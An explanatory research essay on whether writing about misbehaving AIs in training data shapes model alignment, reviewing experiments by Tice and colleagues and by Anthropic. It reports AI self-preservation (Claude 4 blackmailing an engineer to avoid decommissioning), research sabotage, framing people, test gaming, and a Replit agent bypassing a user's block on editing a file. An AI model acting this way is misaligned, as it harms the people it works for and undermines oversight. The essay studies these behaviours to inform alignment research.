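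Timing must be part of the explanation, since later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, but it can't be the whole explanation. For the model trained on these documents throughout, midtraining also included about 500 million tokens of them, yet its misalignment rate fell sharply in the first few billion tokens of that stage. Tice and colleagues call this unexpected and found no obvious mistake in the set-up that would explain it.

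There are several other possibilities:

- After 5 billion tokens of documents about bad AIs, the model may have predicted them so well that more of them barely changed its parameters.
- It may have learned to treat accounts of misbehaving AIs as one kind of document and questions addressed to itself as another.
- The difference may be partly luck. A full training run cost about $35,000, so the researchers trained each version only once, and nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs.

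The documents' 5 billion pretraining tokens equal about a ninth of the text that the filter flagged. But if, hypothetically, only a tenth of the flagged text shows AIs misbehaving, the documents roughly doubled the model's exposure to the trope. A small effect would be much better evidence of saturation if exposure doubled than if it grew by a ninth.

Tice and colleagues post-trained every model on the same 2.15 million example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers. Surprisingly, the model that had trained on documents about bad AIs throughout its earlier training then gave fewer misaligned answers (27%) than the model trained on ordinary text (41%). The researchers suggest that early exposure may give a model a clear idea of bad behaviour, which makes the behaviour easier for post-training to remove. Models that trained on the documents only at the end of that earlier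 training still gave more misaligned answers than the ordinary-text model.

These results undermine the simple version of the third premise. A model trained with text about bad AIs spread throughout its training data behaved better than one given a tenth as much text late in training, both before and after post-training. Text about a film that people have discussed for fifty years mostly enters during pretraining, mixed with everything else, so the late additions are a poor guide to its effect. The models with added text spread throughout are a closer comparison, and the extra text did them little harm.

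### Fictional AIs that behave well

Tice and colleagues also rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a steadfast AI companion. This produced 5,219 texts totaling 881 million tokens, or about 169,000 tokens each. A second set had 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous being known only by an invented label. The researchers added each set to the midtraining data of a model whose other text they had filtered.

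The fiction had far less effect than the documents about specific high-stakes situations. Those documents averaged only about 740 tokens and were almost entirely about an AI's choice, while most of a novel is about other characters, scenery and plot. They also resembled the test questions more closely. The researchers add that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to generalize from good manners in a story to a decision about seizing power. The fiction did help somewhat when they told the model to answer as the virtuous being from the stories.

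If length dilutes the effect, a 200-word plot summary of *2001* may shape a model's predictions more per word than the novel does.

Anthropic has had better results with stories. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes committed blackmail in a fictional test. In the test, the model learns from a company's emails that an engineer is about to decommission it and is having an affair. The researchers concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when the model was acting through software tools in an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI would behave in such a story.

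In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the misalignment rate was still quite high under the name Claude. The safety training seems to have become partly tied to the name, so that the model's older expectations had more influence under another name. The result doesn't show where those expectations came from.

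Researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. They then gave it ordinary chat training and compared it with a model that had not been trained on the stories. The stories were clearly fictional and weren't about blackmail, but they significantly reduced misbehaviour on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes.

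With a larger collection that combined stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, but this drop can't be attributed to the stories alone. In a separate comparison, though, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the constitutional documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories just showed an AI character handling a difficult conversation with patience and good sense.

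Fourteen million tokens would be about 0.0002% of the pretraining text of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model (Anthropic doesn't publish the figure for Claude). The stories still had an effect, so a model's expectations don't simply follow the share of each kind of text. The stories probably worked because they came after pretraining, with only chat training between them and the test. This makes the amount of text about HAL less worrying, since a developer may be able to outweigh decades of it with a few thousand stories added after pretraining.

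Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude most likely learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction, but none of their experiments tests this hypothesis. Stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail whether the tendency to blackmail came from *2001*, from articles about AI risk, or from thrillers in which humans blackmail each other. Testing the hypothesis would require removing AI fiction from a pretraining corpus, leaving everything else in place, and measuring the blackmail rate of a model trained on it. Tice and colleagues' filter removed too much other material to serve as that test.

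### The objection that post-training dominates

Readers have told the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, that its scenarios could cause the misbehaviour they describe. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. Claude 4 mostly behaved like the helpful assistant it was trained to be, not like the Terminator. It even seemed to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, which is not typical of fictional robots. When it misbehaved, for example by flattering users, the cause was more often something developers had accidentally rewarded.

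The post also explains defiance without relying on stories. It describes an AI agent on Replit, a site for building software, that kept trying to edit a file after users had told it not to. When they blocked its access, it wrote a separate program to bypass the block, then tried to persuade them to make the change. AI Futures Project attributes this behavior to training that rewards success on hard tasks. A model could therefore end up acting like HAL even if HAL's story had no influence on it. AI Futures Project expected this kind of training to grow to about half of all computing by 2026 and to matter more as it grew, but acknowledged that the training's influence might not match its share of computing.

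The main experimental evidence on this question comes from a study by Anthropic. Researchers trained one copy of Claude on invented documents claiming that Claude constantly games its tests, and another on documents claiming that it never does. The first copy gamed a difficult test more often than the second, but almost every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of the difference.

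Results from Tice and colleagues give the objection some support. Before post-training, the models with documents about good and bad AIs added at the very end were 73 percentage points apart on the covered questions. Afterwards, they were 33 points apart. The same table lists scores of 13% and 14% for the Allen Institute's 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models after their own post-training. Neither model had been given millions of documents about good AIs, and their web text presumably includes plenty about Skynet.

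On the other hand, the 33-point difference that remained after post-training is large. The models also generally kept their post-training misalignment rates after further training on programming and multiple-choice questions. The weakness of this evidence is that the safety examples used in post-training dealt mostly with users who ask for dangerous or offensive material, and hardly covered deception or the pursuit of power. Post-training on those subjects might well have closed more of the gap.

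Kutasov and colleagues took several versions of a small Claude model, some of which had trained on documents about Claude's constitution, and gave them all reinforcement learning that rewards harmless answers. All of them improved, and the versions that started ahead stayed ahead. Text from earlier training can therefore still make a difference after fairly serious post-training, at least when developers write the text for that purpose and use it late in that earlier training.

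I think the best reply to the AI Futures post is a reader's comment below it. The reader suggests that post-training may dominate in situations like those it covered, while a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on characters it learned in pretraining. Anthropic later gave a similar explanation for the blackmail. This explanation also implies that good behaviour in ordinary chats, such as the post describes in Claude 4, isn't much evidence about the cases that worry people. Developers can close gaps in post-training by extending it to more situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved on the same set of tests, but they warn that other situations might still bring out the problem.

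The post also argues, as Turner did, that a few writers add too little text to matter. That argument doesn't apply to the decades of writing about *2001* and *The Terminator*.

### Varied retellings and repeated copies

No experiment covered here tests whether a thousand copies of one summary of a story, such as *2001*, would change a model's behaviour more than a thousand independent reviews would. The closest evidence comes from training on facts, and it favours restatements over repetition when a model has to apply what it has learned.

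Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour seem to assume that variety helps. Tice and colleagues had about 2,800 different documents written for each situation and each outcome, including research papers, news articles and film summaries. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred types of document, divide them into several thousand subtypes, and write a few examples of each. They also banned common names such as Chen and Sarah, which language models tend to overuse. Neither group trained a comparison model on one good document repeated thousands of times, so we can't tell how much the variety contributed.

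Anthropic ran one controlled test of variety in reinforcement learning. The researchers kept the users' requests the same but added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need to some of them. Behaviour on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved somewhat faster with the varied versions. This suggests that a lesson transfers better when training presents it in different settings, though user requests are very different from film reviews.

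The influence scores give a more specific reason to expect copies to be less useful. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much different sentences would help a model complete it. Rewording hardly mattered as long as the country came before the name. When the name came first, the sentence helped no more than the name alone would have.

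For *2001*, this means that "Bowman orders HAL to open the doors, and HAL refuses" could make a refusal more likely after an order, while "HAL's refusal follows an order from Bowman" might not. A thousand copies of a summary all have the same word order, whereas independent retellings will include both orders. The scores describe only small changes to a finished model, and full training might overcome this dependence on word order.

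Model size also matters. In an 810-million-parameter model, the passages ranked most influential on the shutdown answer shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing", but one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages were related to the answer even though they shared little of its wording. A thousand differently worded accounts of HAL therefore probably push a large model in the same direction.

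The content of the accounts could matter more than their number. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passes up a chance to do something unethical. The misalignment rate on similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned openly about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. If bad examples work in the same way, a review that explains HAL's reasons would affect a model more than a quotation of its refusal, but most derivative text leaves the reasons out.

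### Fiction and rejected actions

A model might learn less from a story if it can tell that the story is fiction. The Anthropic results rule out the possibility that models learn nothing from such stories, because clearly fictional stories improved behaviour, but they don't show whether a fictional label weakens the effect. Testing that would require presenting the same events to one model as a short story and to another as a news report. Tice and colleagues mixed both forms in their documents and measured only the combined effect. Their rewritten novels did worse than the mixture, but the novels were also much longer and had calmer plots.

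The evidence is better for actions that an AI considers and rejects. Many of the documents about good AIs describe the misaligned option in detail before the AI turns it down, yet training on these documents produced some of the lowest misalignment rates in the experiment. The model must have learned something from how each account ended, because treating every description of bad behaviour as an example to follow should have made it worse.

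Most people who write about *2001* treat the murders as wrong, whereas the documents about bad AIs gave the AI's own reasons for rejecting the better choice. Real writing about the film may therefore do less harm per word than those documents did, but none of these studies tested this. Anthropic chose to be careful. Its instructions for writing documents allowed criticism of the constitution but banned any quotation in which Claude misbehaves, in case the model took it as a description of itself.

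Models also seem to learn more from good behaviour when the character has a reason to behave badly. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers placed an instruction to stop at nothing in front of transcripts in which the assistant behaved well anyway. Training on these reduced misbehaviour more than training on the same answers without the instruction. By that logic, *2010*, in which HAL helps the crew escape despite facing destruction, would be better training material than a story about a robot that is never tempted.
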